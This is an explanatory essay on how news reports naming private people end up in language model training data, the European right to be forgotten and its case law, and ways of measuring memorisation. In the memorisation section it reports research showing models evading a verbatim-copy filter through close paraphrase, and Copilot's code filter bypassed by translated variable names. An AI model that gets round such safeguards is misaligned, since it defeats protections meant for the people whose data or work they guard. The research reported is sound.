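# Personal details from news reports in language models and the right to be forgotten

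## How people in the news end up in language models, and what the right to be forgotten is

A language model is a program that writes text, such as answers to questions, by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Companies train them on very large collections of text, mostly from the web, including news reports. These reports name suspects, victims, witnesses, people who have gone bankrupt and people who have lost lawsuits. Most of them never held public office, and the public interest that justified printing their names often fades long before the page disappears.

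European law gives people named in news reports what is commonly called the right to be forgotten. They can ask a search engine to stop listing an old report in the results for their name, and in some cases can ask an organisation to delete the data altogether. The right was developed for pages and links, which can be taken down, but a trained model contains neither. Computer scientists and lawyers still disagree about whether a model nonetheless retains what a newspaper printed about a private person, and what erasure would then mean.

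Marta K., an invented person, will serve as the test case. In 2011 a court convicted her of a minor theft. Three local news reports gave her full name, and a news agency distributed one of them to about forty other sites. Enough time has passed that the conviction is now spent, which means that under her country's law it no longer counts against her for most purposes.

### From a local report to a training corpus

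Once the agency has sent the story out, the local paper controls only its own copy. Each of the forty sites hosts another copy, often word for word the same, and these copies don't change when the paper corrects or deletes the original.

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save copies for anyone to use. Its collection has over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion each month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers.

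It doesn't include pages behind a login, such as much of social media, but open local news sites are easy to collect.

Common Crawl also keeps a separate news archive, which finds articles through news sites' machine-readable feeds. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, processed the whole archive from August 2016 to April 2026 and counted 1.357 billion articles. They estimate that these contain 1.19 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. The articles come from 103,052 registered domains, and two thirds of them rank below the million most visited sites on the web, so small outlets are well represented. Some of the material may not be news. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) examined six months of the archive and found that more than 92,000 of about 104 million items came from the shoe company Nike.

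The news reports about Marta K. date from 2011, too early for the news archive. The general crawl could include them, though, because any month's sample can contain a page from 2011 that is still online.

Many publishers have since tried to keep crawlers out. Lazzaroni and colleagues observed a drop in the archive's monthly volume from mid-2023, about when news sites began blocking Common Crawl's crawler, though they don't assert a cause. Blocking a crawler prevents new visits but doesn't remove copies made on earlier ones, and those copies can easily outlast the originals. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, compared a crawl of South Slavic websites from 2021 and 2022 with one from 2024 and found only about 20% of the earlier texts in the second. The second crawl may have missed some of the rest, but the researchers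 think most of it has disappeared from the web. The first corpus still contains those texts, and developers have widely used it to train language models.

Developers rarely train on a raw web crawl. They remove menus, advertisements and spam, then score the remaining text. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, reports that the developers of that open model sorted a pool of 8 trillion tokens into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, and drew more heavily on some of the resulting 480 groups than on others. A four-sentence court report may well score badly in such a scheme, but the scores reflect topic and quality, not whether the page names a private person.

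Some developers remove duplicates such as the forty agency copies. Lazzaroni and colleagues kept duplicates on purpose, so that others could study how stories spread, and they cite an argument that removing duplicates across many years of crawls can make a model worse. The web part of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, comes with repeated passages marked for removal. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained its own models on this data and left in those passages, which appear in 14.3% of the documents. The story of Marta K.'s theft could therefore enter training once or forty times, and repetition strongly affects what a model retains.

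### How much of the training text is news

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that labels web pages by format and ran it over a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens. News articles made up 9.0% of the tokens, and press releases and other organisational news made up another 3.4%. The 9.0% figure somewhat understates journalism's share, because the researchers classed profiles, obituaries and long reads as nonfiction writing and newspaper interviews as transcripts.

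Filtering lowered the share of news articles to 6.7% when Wettig and colleagues used a filter that favours educational pages, and to 3.9% when they used one that favours text resembling chatbot conversations. *FLUX* (2026) gives the newest figure, 4.87% of a filtered web corpus, using a classification modelled on the same scheme.

*SwaFlow* gives the Common Crawl portion of Dolma 3 as 4.79 trillion tokens, or 76% of the mix by weight. If 5% of that were news, it would come to about 240 billion tokens, or some 270 million articles at the average length of 879 tokens that Lazzaroni and colleagues measured. This estimate is rough, because the two groups count tokens differently and nobody has published the news share of this corpus. Even so, it is far larger than the English Wikipedia portion of the same mix, which has 2.7 billion tokens.

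News makes up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that it accounts for over 70% of the texts in their Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin corpora and for 30 to 40% in Croatian and Slovenian. They counted texts where Wettig and colleagues counted tokens, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the different units can't explain so wide a gap. In German, news supplies 57% of the public-domain tokens in the openly licensed corpus of *The German Commons* (2025). Text out of copyright tends to be old, and many of the people in it are presumably dead, which puts them outside data protection law. A model for a small language, trained on the live web, is more likely to contain a living person's court case.

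### Answering from the weights and answering by retrieval

In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, then adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. Suppose one of the local reports contains the words "Marta K. admitted the theft". The adjustment makes "theft" slightly more probable after "Marta K. admitted the". The model repeats this procedure over trillions of tokens, nearly all of them about something else.

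When training ends, the developer keeps the weights. If somebody asks about Marta K., the model computes an answer token by token from the question and the weights alone. It has no copy of the report to look up and no list of pages that mention her.

A search engine, by contrast, collects pages, indexes them and returns links to them. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) draw this contrast in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* and point out that products now combine search engines with language models. Microsoft put the model GPT-4 into its search engine Bing, and Google gave its model Gemini access to web search. In a process called retrieval, such products can look up pages while the user waits and give their text to the model, which then uses it to write an answer.

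A chatbot can therefore get the details of Marta K.'s theft through retrieval or from its weights. If a newspaper deletes its report, retrieval will stop finding that copy once the search index is updated, but the model's weights won't change. A later model may lack the details, but only if its developer trains on a fresh crawl and the other forty copies are gone too.

### The law's terms, and the case of Mario Costeja

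The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes true and public information, such as an accurate report of a public trial. The person the data are about, here Marta K., is the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it must answer her requests.

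Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives a person "the right to obtain from the controller the erasure of personal data" about him or her without undue delay. The right applies only on certain grounds and has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, the controller must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased.

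The right to be forgotten predates the GDPR and began with two newspaper notices. On 19 January 1998 *La Vanguardia*, a daily with a large circulation in Catalonia, printed a list of properties that the Spanish social security authorities had seized for unpaid debts and were about to auction. The list was on page 23 and included almost twenty properties, according to Derecho Leer's *The unforgettable story of the seizure to the defaulter Mario Costeja González* (2014). One of them belonged to Mario Costeja González and his wife. A second notice followed on 9 March. Ten years later the newspaper began digitising its archive back to the first issue of 1881, and a page from 1998 became a search result.

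In March 2010 Costeja complained to the Spanish data protection agency. Anyone who searched for his name on Google got links to the two notices, although the debt proceedings had been over for years and were, he argued, now entirely irrelevant. He asked that the newspaper remove or alter the pages, or use technical tools to shield them from search engines. He also asked that Google remove or conceal the data in its search results. The agency rejected the request against the newspaper because the Ministry of Labour had ordered the notices so that as many bidders as possible would see them. It upheld the request against Google. Google challenged the decision in court, and the Spanish judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR.

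Google argued that a search engine handles everything on the web without singling out personal data, and that its operator neither knows of those data nor controls them. The Court rejected this in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014). It held that collecting, storing and displaying personal data is processing even if somebody else has already published them, and that the company that determines the purposes and means of the search service is a controller. The judges put much weight on the fact that a search for a name gives any internet user a structured overview of a person, assembled from information that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. For that reason, a link in the results can intrude on private life more than the page it leads to.

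The data subject can therefore go straight to the search engine, even if the page stays online and its publication is lawful. The CJEU reasoned that websites copy one another easily and some publishers are beyond the reach of EU law, so a person who first had to win against every publisher would have no effective protection. This reasoning fits Marta K.'s forty copies well. The Court also held that processing accurate data can be lawful at first but become unlawful with time, once the data are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" for their purpose. The person need not show any harm. As a rule, their rights outweigh both the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page under that name, unless there is a reason to decide otherwise, such as the person's role in public life. Later rulings have worked out when such exceptions apply to old news.

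The CJEU interpreted the law and left the last finding of fact to the Spanish court, so it did not itself order Google to remove anything. But it made clear that, sixteen years after publication and with no apparent special public interest, Costeja could require Google to remove the links from the results for his name. Under this remedy, called delisting, the notices could stay in *La Vanguardia*'s archive, and a search for other words could still lead to them. Google set up a request form, and Zhang and colleagues report that it processed 3.2 million requests in the five years to May 2019, with news sites among the most frequent targets. Costeja himself gained little obscurity, because the judgment names him and describes his debts, as does nearly every account of the right to be forgotten that crawlers have collected since.

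### What Marta K. would ask for

Marta K. would want the newspapers to remove her name from their reports, or at least add an instruction to the page that keeps search engines from listing it. She would have to ask the forty other sites as well. She would want a search engine to remove some forty links from the results for her name, which is the kind of removal Costeja wanted. One request would cover all the links, but she would need to make a separate request to each search engine. Someone searching for thefts in her town in 2011 could still find the story.

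With a language model, she has no web address to point to. She wants a chatbot not to mention the theft when somebody asks about her. When the chatbot relies on retrieval, deletion and delisting may partly help. When it answers from its weights, the developer could try to change the model so that it can no longer connect her name with the theft, or could leave the model alone and have the system withhold the answer. The two approaches may look identical to the person asking.

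She would also find it harder than Costeja did to prove her case. He could type in his name and print out the results. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, and the weights may still retain information about the theft even when an answer leaves it out.

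## When personal details in the news stop being of public interest

Public interest in a personal detail has lapsed when a newspaper once had good reason to print it with the person's name, but readers no longer have a strong enough reason to find it under that name. The event itself can still matter. For example, a fatal road accident from 1994 can be useful to someone studying drink-driving even if the driver's name no longer adds anything.

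A detail of this kind is not secret, and because it is true, the person's complaint differs from a libel claim. In *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), two businessmen known as NT1 and NT2 wanted Google to delist reports of their old convictions. Mr Justice Warby, in the English High Court, remarked that the phrase "right to be forgotten" may mislead in such cases. Apart from some complaints of inaccuracy, the men wanted accurate information kept out of the search results for their names, and the public record would stay as it was.

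Mere embarrassment is harder to treat as a separate category, because the harm a person must show depends on the remedy. The CJEU held in *Costeja* that a person seeking delisting need not show harm. But the European Court of Human Rights held in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) that a person who wants a newspaper to alter its archive must give evidence of serious harm to their private life. That court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both private life and freedom of expression. The court has also held that the public's appetite for gossip or sensation does not amount to public interest.

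### What the courts weigh

The CJEU (2019) listed the relevant factors in *GC and Others*. Google had refused delisting requests from four people in France, and the French data protection authority had declined to intervene. GC had been a candidate in local elections while she worked for a mayor, and a satirical photomontage on YouTube referred to an intimate relationship between them. By the time Google refused her request, she was no longer a candidate or the mayor's employee. AF had been a spokesman for the Church of Scientology, and a newspaper had named him in an article about a member's suicide. BH had been questioned in an investigation of party funding that began in 1995. The case against him ended without a trial in 2010, but most of the articles dated from the start of the investigation and didn't mention the outcome. A court had sentenced ED to seven years for sexual assaults on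 children.

The CJEU left the French courts to decide the four requests and told search engines how to assess reports of criminal proceedings that later events have made out of date. Search engines must consider the seriousness of the offence, the outcome of the case, the time that has passed, and the person's role in public life and past conduct. They must also consider the report's content, its effect on the person, and how much the public needs it at the time of the request. The timing matters for somebody like GC, whose public role had ended.

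Information about criminal proceedings has extra protection in EU law, even if nobody ever proved the offence. A search engine operator may keep a link to such information in the results for a person's name only if this is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. If the link stays, the operator must arrange the results so that the current legal position comes first. BH could therefore lose his delisting claim and still have the outcome of his case listed above the accusation.

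Unlike the other factors, proven inaccuracy is not weighed against freedom of expression. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group and that they considered false. *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), the CJEU's press release on *TU and RE v Google*, explains that the search engine must remove a link if the person proves that more than a minor part of the content is manifestly inaccurate. The person doesn't need a court judgment against the website, but has to collect the evidence, because the search engine isn't required to investigate. Someone whose old conviction was reported correctly has to argue about time and relevance instead.

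NT1 and NT2 did argue about those things, before the same judge, and got opposite results. Both were businessmen with spent convictions for conspiracy. A jury convicted NT1 of conspiracy to account falsely, and he received a four-year sentence. NT2 pleaded guilty to conspiracy to carry out surveillance and received six months.

Warby found that NT1 had never accepted his guilt, had misled the public and the court, and was still in business. People who dealt with him could use the old reports to judge his honesty. NT2 had shown remorse and now worked in a quite different field, where his offence had little relevance, and the judge saw no risk that he would repeat it. He ordered Google to delist only the reports about NT2. He also found one newspaper item about NT2 misleading, but NT1 proved none of his six complaints of inaccuracy.

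The men's sentences mattered too. NT1's conviction was spent only because Parliament had changed the law in 2014, and with a slightly longer sentence it would never have become spent. But the judge gave most attention to what each man was doing now. This makes sense if the purpose of keeping a link is to warn people, since a warning is useful only while the danger continues. It also makes the test hard to apply outside a courtroom, because a Google employee reading a web form hasn't watched the person give evidence, as Warby had.

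The seriousness of a crime doesn't by itself decide whether the offender's name should stay easy to find. In 1982 a German court convicted a man of murder, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* named him in three articles that it put online, free of charge, in 1999. He discovered them in 2009, seven years after his release. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected his claim because the trial belonged to contemporary history and his name was inseparable from it. The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed with that reasoning in its 2019 decision *Right to be forgotten I*, which the European Court of Human Rights summarised in *Hurbain*. It held that people can make a fresh start only if some matters can stay in the past, and that the lower court had not properly examined how the articles affected him so many years later. It also held that nobody has a right to edit the public record to suit their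 self-image. It wanted the lower court to consider measures short of deletion, such as keeping the articles intact but making them harder to find through a search for the man's name.

### The doctor and the newspaper archive

*Hurbain* concerned a Belgian doctor, G., who caused a crash in 1994 while under the influence of alcohol, killing two people and injuring three. The daily *Le Soir* named him in an article of about twenty lines on several fatal accidents. A court gave him a suspended two-year sentence in 2000, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, a court order that cleared his criminal record. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online. The article became the first Google result for his name, and G. feared that he would lose patients or his job.

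G. asked *Le Soir* to remove the article or take out his name. The newspaper refused and instead asked Google to delist the page, but apparently received no answer. G. then sued, and the Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with the letter X and pay one euro in damages. Hurbain complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the order violated his freedom of expression.

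The European Court of Human Rights set out seven criteria for requests to alter an online archive. Several resemble the CJEU's: the nature of the information, the time since the events and since publication, whether the information is still of interest, how well known the person is and how they have behaved, and the harm to them. Because the defendant is a newspaper, courts must also consider how easily people can reach the article, since a free archive exposes a person more than a subscriber-only one, and how the measure would affect press freedom.

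G. had a strong case on most of these points. He was unknown, had avoided publicity, and appeared in no other coverage of the accident. The article had no historical importance, and his name added nothing to what it said about road safety. The Belgian court had said that leaving the article online gave him a "virtual criminal record", which patients and colleagues could find even though his official record was clear. The judges in Strasbourg ruled by twelve votes to five that there had been no violation of press freedom.

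The ruling is easy to overstate, because the court asked only whether the Belgian judges had weighed the interests properly. Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority, wrote that he might have decided otherwise as a Belgian judge. In the earlier case of *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany*, the same court had accepted a German refusal to anonymise reports about two men convicted of murdering a well-known actor. The men had approached the press themselves while trying to reopen their case. Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, defends the later outcome as a fair balance. That seems right on G.'s facts, but the ruling is much less helpful to anyone whose crime attracted wide attention.

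The court's survey of 33 European countries also suggests that such orders are rare. Courts or authorities in twelve of the countries had dealt with requests to remove or anonymise personal data on news sites, and those in four had granted one. In the only two instances that concerned a prosecution or conviction, the person had been acquitted or the information was false, whereas G.'s conviction was real.

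### Delisting, updating, anonymising and deleting

Most courts choose the mildest remedy that will help. Delisting is one of the mildest, and a newspaper can do something similar by keeping the article out of external search engines or its own site search.

Spain's Constitutional Court chose that last measure in 2018 for two people whom *El País* had named in a 1985 report on their detention for drug trafficking. It ordered the newspaper to stop its internal search from returning the report when someone searched for their names, but refused to order the names removed from the text. Readers could still find the report by subject, date or place, so the judges thought altering it would restrict the press more than necessary.

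If a newspaper reported an arrest but never reported the acquittal, a note can correct the impression while preserving the original article. Italy's Court of Cassation generally prefers such updates to deletion, which it treats as a last resort. The Belgian judges considered a note useless for G., because telling readers that he had been rehabilitated would also have reminded them of the crime.

Anonymisation removes the name and leaves the rest of the article. Some articles lose more from this than others. In G.'s case, the remaining text was still a good report about road deaths. But when two French traders wanted their names removed from a report about penalties they had received, the French Court of Cassation refused in 2016, partly because the article would have been pointless without their names.

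The full version of an article can remain available even after an order to anonymise it. *Le Soir* anonymised its article in November 2014, but in late 2021 the Belgian government and G. found that the newspaper's search engine still led to the full version. The publisher had to anonymise it again. The newspaper also offered to send the original to anyone who asked by email, and the printed copies were unchanged.

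A crawler that gathers text to train language models can still collect a person's name from a page that has been delisted or updated. An update adds a correction but leaves the name and the old story in place. Only anonymisation or deletion keeps the name out of the next crawl, and European courts are least willing to order those two remedies.

### How requests fare in practice

Google decides requests first, and few disputes reach a judge. What outsiders know about its decisions comes largely from the company itself. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analyses Google's records of the 3.2 million requests it had received by 2019. Each request concerned a single web address, so one person could account for many. 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation management services, made 16% of the requests. The total is therefore a poor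 measure of how many ordinary people know how to use the procedure.

Delisting can also reveal the person it is meant to protect. A delisted article disappears from the results for one name but still appears in searches for the other people in it. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) used this difference to identify 80 of the people who had requested delisting, starting from 283 British media pages that they knew Google had delisted. They also found two delisted pages that nobody had previously made public. Crime and road accidents were among the main subjects of the delisted pages. The method takes effort and works best for someone who already has the article, so it is more useful to a journalist or an activist looking for hidden pages than to an employer searching for an applicant's name.

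Some newspapers reconsider old crime reports though no law requires it. In the United States, where the European right doesn't apply, the news site Cleveland.com began considering requests in 2018 to remove names from old stories about minor crimes. *The Boston Globe* started a similar programme, Fresh Start, in 2021. Editors can judge the story as a whole, and they know why they printed the name. However, their decision covers only their own copy, and the person can't challenge a refusal in court.

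In October 2026 a court in Milan found that Google's overly standardised, automated replies to right-to-be-forgotten requests did not comply with the GDPR's rules on erasure and on the right to object, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. Members of an Italian association, Algopolio, had brought a collective action against three Google companies. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di modificare le* (2026) reports that the court gave Google until 15 November to let people submit supporting documents and to explain refusals in terms they can understand.

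Google disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal. A spokesperson quoted in Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) said dedicated teams of people carefully examine each case. Barbara Randazzo, a lawyer for the claimants, read the decision as requiring individual procedures instead of automated ones.

The order concerns procedure, which largely determines whether the criteria are of any use. After *TU and RE*, people must prove an inaccuracy with evidence. NT2 won because a judge believed his account of his remorse and his present work. Somebody who can't attach a rehabilitation order or a letter from an employer has little chance of showing any of this. A person who receives a stock refusal can't tell whether Google thought the crime too serious, the conviction too recent or the evidence too weak.

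### Whether public facts should stay free to reuse

There is a serious case against all of these remedies. Criminal trials are public for good reasons, including that they let citizens see whom the state punishes and why. If a newspaper may lawfully print a true report, it is hard to see why a search engine, a historian or anybody else should need permission to repeat it later. Warby accepted part of this argument in NT1's case, finding that a business crime, its prosecution and its punishment were essentially public matters, and that NT1 could not have expected privacy when the court convicted him. The European Court of Human Rights likewise holds that people can't complain about losing their reputation as a foreseeable result of their own crime.

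Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that sharing information breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which people originally shared it, even if the information isn't secret. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but not the patient's employer. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied the theory to language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They argued that people whose writing is accessible on the web did not necessarily mean it for every use, and that developers should train models on text that people explicitly produced for the public.

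The theory explains why a news report can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. In 2011, the readers of a local paper learned what their court had done that week. An employer who searches for an applicant's name fifteen years later reads the same information for a different purpose, without the surrounding news and perhaps without any other facts about the applicant. In the Costeja case, the CJEU raised a similar objection to the profile that a search engine assembles from scattered pages.

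But news is a difficult case for this reply. Reporters write for the public, with no limit on who may read or repeat their work, so a newspaper article seems to meet the condition that Brown and colleagues set. Anyone who objects to its later use has to argue that the norms of court reporting include an expectation that the story will fade. They probably did when old newspapers sat in library basements, but it is debatable whether that was a norm or just a side effect of paper, and the theory alone doesn't settle it. The courts have done better by asking directly what the name still contributes and how it affects the person.

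The five dissenting judges in *Hurbain* put the press's objections most forcefully. They feared that publishers constantly at risk of lawsuits would leave out names from the start or give in to weak requests to save money. They expected printed archives to disappear, leaving an altered digital copy as the only record. They argued that nobody can know in advance which details will matter, since an unknown person may later become prominent. They would have sent people to the search engines first, and protected archives by a stricter test than one that weighs privacy and expression equally.

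The majority conceded much of this by making the integrity of archives its guiding principle. It also answered the fear of constant revision by requiring a publisher to review an old article only when somebody asks and gives reasons. Still, the dissenters were right that no court can decide today what a biographer will want in fifty years. That is a strong objection to deletion but a weaker one to delisting, which leaves the text in place for the biographer. Delisting does make the article harder to find, because people who don't know it exists will rarely look for it except by searching for the person's name. Sixteen media and free-expression bodies, which intervened in *Hurbain* through ARTICLE 19, therefore treated even delisting as a restriction on the press, although a lesser one.

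### Marta K. and a politician with the same conviction

Marta K. has a good claim to delisting. Her theft was minor, fifteen years have passed, she holds no public position, and three local reports hardly make the case part of history. Her conviction is spent, though neither the High Court nor the court in Strasbourg treats this as sufficient on its own. It counts against her that theft is an offence of dishonesty, since Warby counted it in NT2's favour that his offence was not. Google could argue that the reports were still useful to her clients if she now managed other people's money, but it would be hard to say who needed them if she worked as a gardener.

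She would have more trouble getting the newspapers to remove her name. She would need evidence of serious harm, such as a job offer withdrawn after a search, and a judge might ask why delisting wasn't enough. The forty copies would help her argument, since each one keeps the story in circulation, but they would also make the remedy less effective, because an order against one newspaper wouldn't affect the others. She would almost certainly not get the reports deleted entirely.

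Suppose a member of parliament committed the same theft in the same year. Voters may reasonably want to consider even an old, minor offence when they judge the honesty of somebody who makes laws and spends public money, so Google could very probably keep the links. The politician would have a stronger case for removal after leaving office, just as GC's position had changed by the time Google considered her request. However, a former minister may remain of public interest for much longer than a former village councillor.

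If Marta K. stood for election next year, the old reports would regain some of their relevance, and the European Court of Human Rights expressly allows for people who return to public attention. A search engine could then restore its links to the reports, and a newspaper that had kept the original article could restore her name. If the newspaper had deleted the article and no copies remained, voters could not recover the information.

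## What it means for a model to have memorised something about a person

A judge deciding about an old news report can read the page, but nobody can read a model's weights in this way. To find out whether a model retains information about Marta K.'s theft, somebody has to query it and interpret the answers. Researchers define memorisation in several ways, and two definitions can give opposite results for the same model and person.

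### Exact copies and near copies

The strictest definition covers verbatim memorisation. A model has memorised a passage from its training data if, given only the first part (the prefix), it continues with the rest (the suffix) word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues call this test discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). Some earlier researchers used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and required the next 50 tokens to match, while others used 32 tokens for each part. Most used greedy sampling, in which the model writes the most probable token at every step and so gives the same output each time.

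The test takes little computing power, and a model is very unlikely to continue a particular court report correctly for 50 tokens by luck. But only someone who has the training text can run it, and it treats a famous speech the same way as a private person's conviction. It also misses any detail that the model paraphrases. If the newspaper printed "Marta K. admitted the theft" and the model writes "Marta K. confessed to stealing", the test does not count the detail as memorised, although a reader learns the same thing.

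Approximate memorisation allows for small differences. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, count a passage as memorised if the model's continuation has a BLEU score above 0.75 against the original. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. In the worst case, twice as many passages counted as memorised under this definition as under the verbatim test. The researchers chose the threshold by reading examples and warn that it can count too many passages or too few.

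The score is particularly unreliable for personal details because it gives a name no more weight than any other word. A near-perfect copy of the court report with somebody else's name in it would score high despite revealing nothing about Marta K., while a paraphrase with her name, the year and the offence correct would score low.

### Why blocking copies leaves the facts in place

Ippolito and colleagues also tested MemFree, a filter designed to stop a model from copying its training data word for word. It checks each token before the model writes it. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence that the filter has stored from the training data, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model has to choose another. For the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, storing every ten-token sequence took 40.5 gigabytes, while storing only those that occurred more than once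 took 1.6 gigabytes. The smaller filter would miss most of a court report that one newspaper published once.

The models got round the filter, though nobody had asked them to, by writing close paraphrases of the training text, with changed punctuation, a spelling mistake or "&" in place of "and". The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant that shares its name with the Microsoft chatbot discussed below. Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With this option on, it would not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, but when the researchers translated the variable names in their prompt into French, it wrote out the function with French names.

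These filters compare strings of characters, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. "Marta K. stole" is also too short for a ten-token filter to catch. A filter for shorter sequences would catch it but also block many ordinary phrases.

For a person in the news, the definition that matters is therefore memorisation of a fact in any wording, meaning that the model can connect the person with the detail because its training text did. Data protection law covers information about a person however it is phrased. The definition matters less in copyright law, which protects an author's wording. In November 2025, a Munich court decided that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

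The definition is harder to apply than the verbatim test. Somebody has to choose the questions and judge whether an answer means the same as the report. The "because" in the definition is even harder to establish, since a correct answer doesn't show where the model got the information.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, deal with the cause directly. They compare models that trained on a document with models that didn't. For a document x,

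mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x.

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly when it has the true preceding text. The researchers trained 400 small models on each of three collections, one of which was news. Each model received a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models trained on any given document and the other 300 did not.

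A news item about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on it predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens than models that weren't. Two almost identical notices about stock options scored only 0.04, because a model could predict either from the many others like it. Reports of specific events generally had intermediate to high scores, and only oddities such as tables and texts in capital letters scored higher. The models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models, so the scores indicate which kinds of text are prone to memorisation, not how much a current chatbot retains.

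This definition improves on the verbatim test by excluding common knowledge and stock phrases, but it can give a misleading result for Marta K. If a developer removed one of the forty agency copies, the model would still learn the story from the others, so the score for that copy would be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of duplicates rose. The model would therefore appear to have memorised less about her the more copies it was trained on. Her case requires a comparison with a model trained on no reports of her theft.

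Developers are unlikely to train a commercial model a second time to find out, let alone 400 times. Researchers still use the definition as a reference point, for instance in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

### How many times somebody has to ask

Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, rather than always choosing the most probable one (greedy sampling), so the same question can produce different answers. A single greedy test can therefore miss memorised text, as Hayes and colleagues show with the model Pythia 12B. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a training passage. Its greedy continuation matched the original for 36 tokens, then diverged because the correct token was only the second most probable, and did not return to the original text. With random sampling, the model produced the whole correct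 continuation 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average to obtain it.

Let q be the probability that one answer contains the detail. The probability that an answer lacks it is 1 − q, and the probability that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − q)^n. The chance of getting the detail at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each answer has a chance q of containing the detail, a user needs at least log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) answers to have a chance p of seeing it at least once. If q is 1%, 69 answers give an even chance and 230 give a 90% chance. If q is 0.1%, the same chances take 693 and 2,302 answers. The answers needn't all go to one person. If a hundred employers each ask once about the same applicant and q is 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them sees the detail.

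Researchers can calculate q for an exact passage without drawing many samples, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a q of 1%. Hayes and colleagues checked the method by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that don't have to write from left to right. Calculating q for a fact in any wording would require adding up the probabilities of every sentence that expresses it, which is impossible, so a tester has to ask many times and count how often the fact appears.

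Testing whether a model reproduces a passage verbatim reveals little about whether it has memorised the facts. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage about a person's offence a probability of 90%. Multiplying those probabilities shows that random sampling would reproduce the passage only about once in 194 attempts, although greedy decoding would produce it every time. The model might still mention the offence in nearly every answer.

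Not seeing a detail in a model's answers is also weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it. If q is 1%, a regulator who asks 50 times still has a 61% chance of never seeing the detail, and would need to ask 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend a general limit for q or n, because a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may not be acceptable for personal information.

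Someone who draws 230 answers from a model also gets many wrong ones and has to work out which are right. A thief can easily check a credit card number by trying it, but an old conviction is harder to check without already having access to the newspaper archive.

### Answers that resemble memorisation

A text can be in the training data without the model having memorised anything from it. Membership inference tests only whether the text was in the training data. Typically, the tester measures how well the model predicts the exact text and compares this with how well it should predict a similar text it wasn't trained on. An unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the data. Even a reliable positive result for the local report wouldn't show that a chatbot mentions the theft to people who ask about Marta K. After a negative result, the model could still have learned the story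 from a report with different wording.

A model can also infer a detail from other facts. Suppose a user writes that Marta K. lost her job at a shop in 2011 after a court appearance, and asks what happened. The model could reasonably infer theft from the question alone, so removing every report of the theft from the training data wouldn't prevent this answer.

A model can guess some details correctly without having memorised anything about the person. A first name often suggests someone's sex, and a surname may suggest a country. The question "What was Marta K. convicted of?" implies that she was convicted, and theft is a common offence, so "theft" is a reasonable guess. To measure the effect of guessing, a tester can ask the same question about invented names. If the model answers "theft" for 5% of those names and 6% of the time for Marta K., guessing explains nearly all of her result, but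 it would explain little of a 60% rate.

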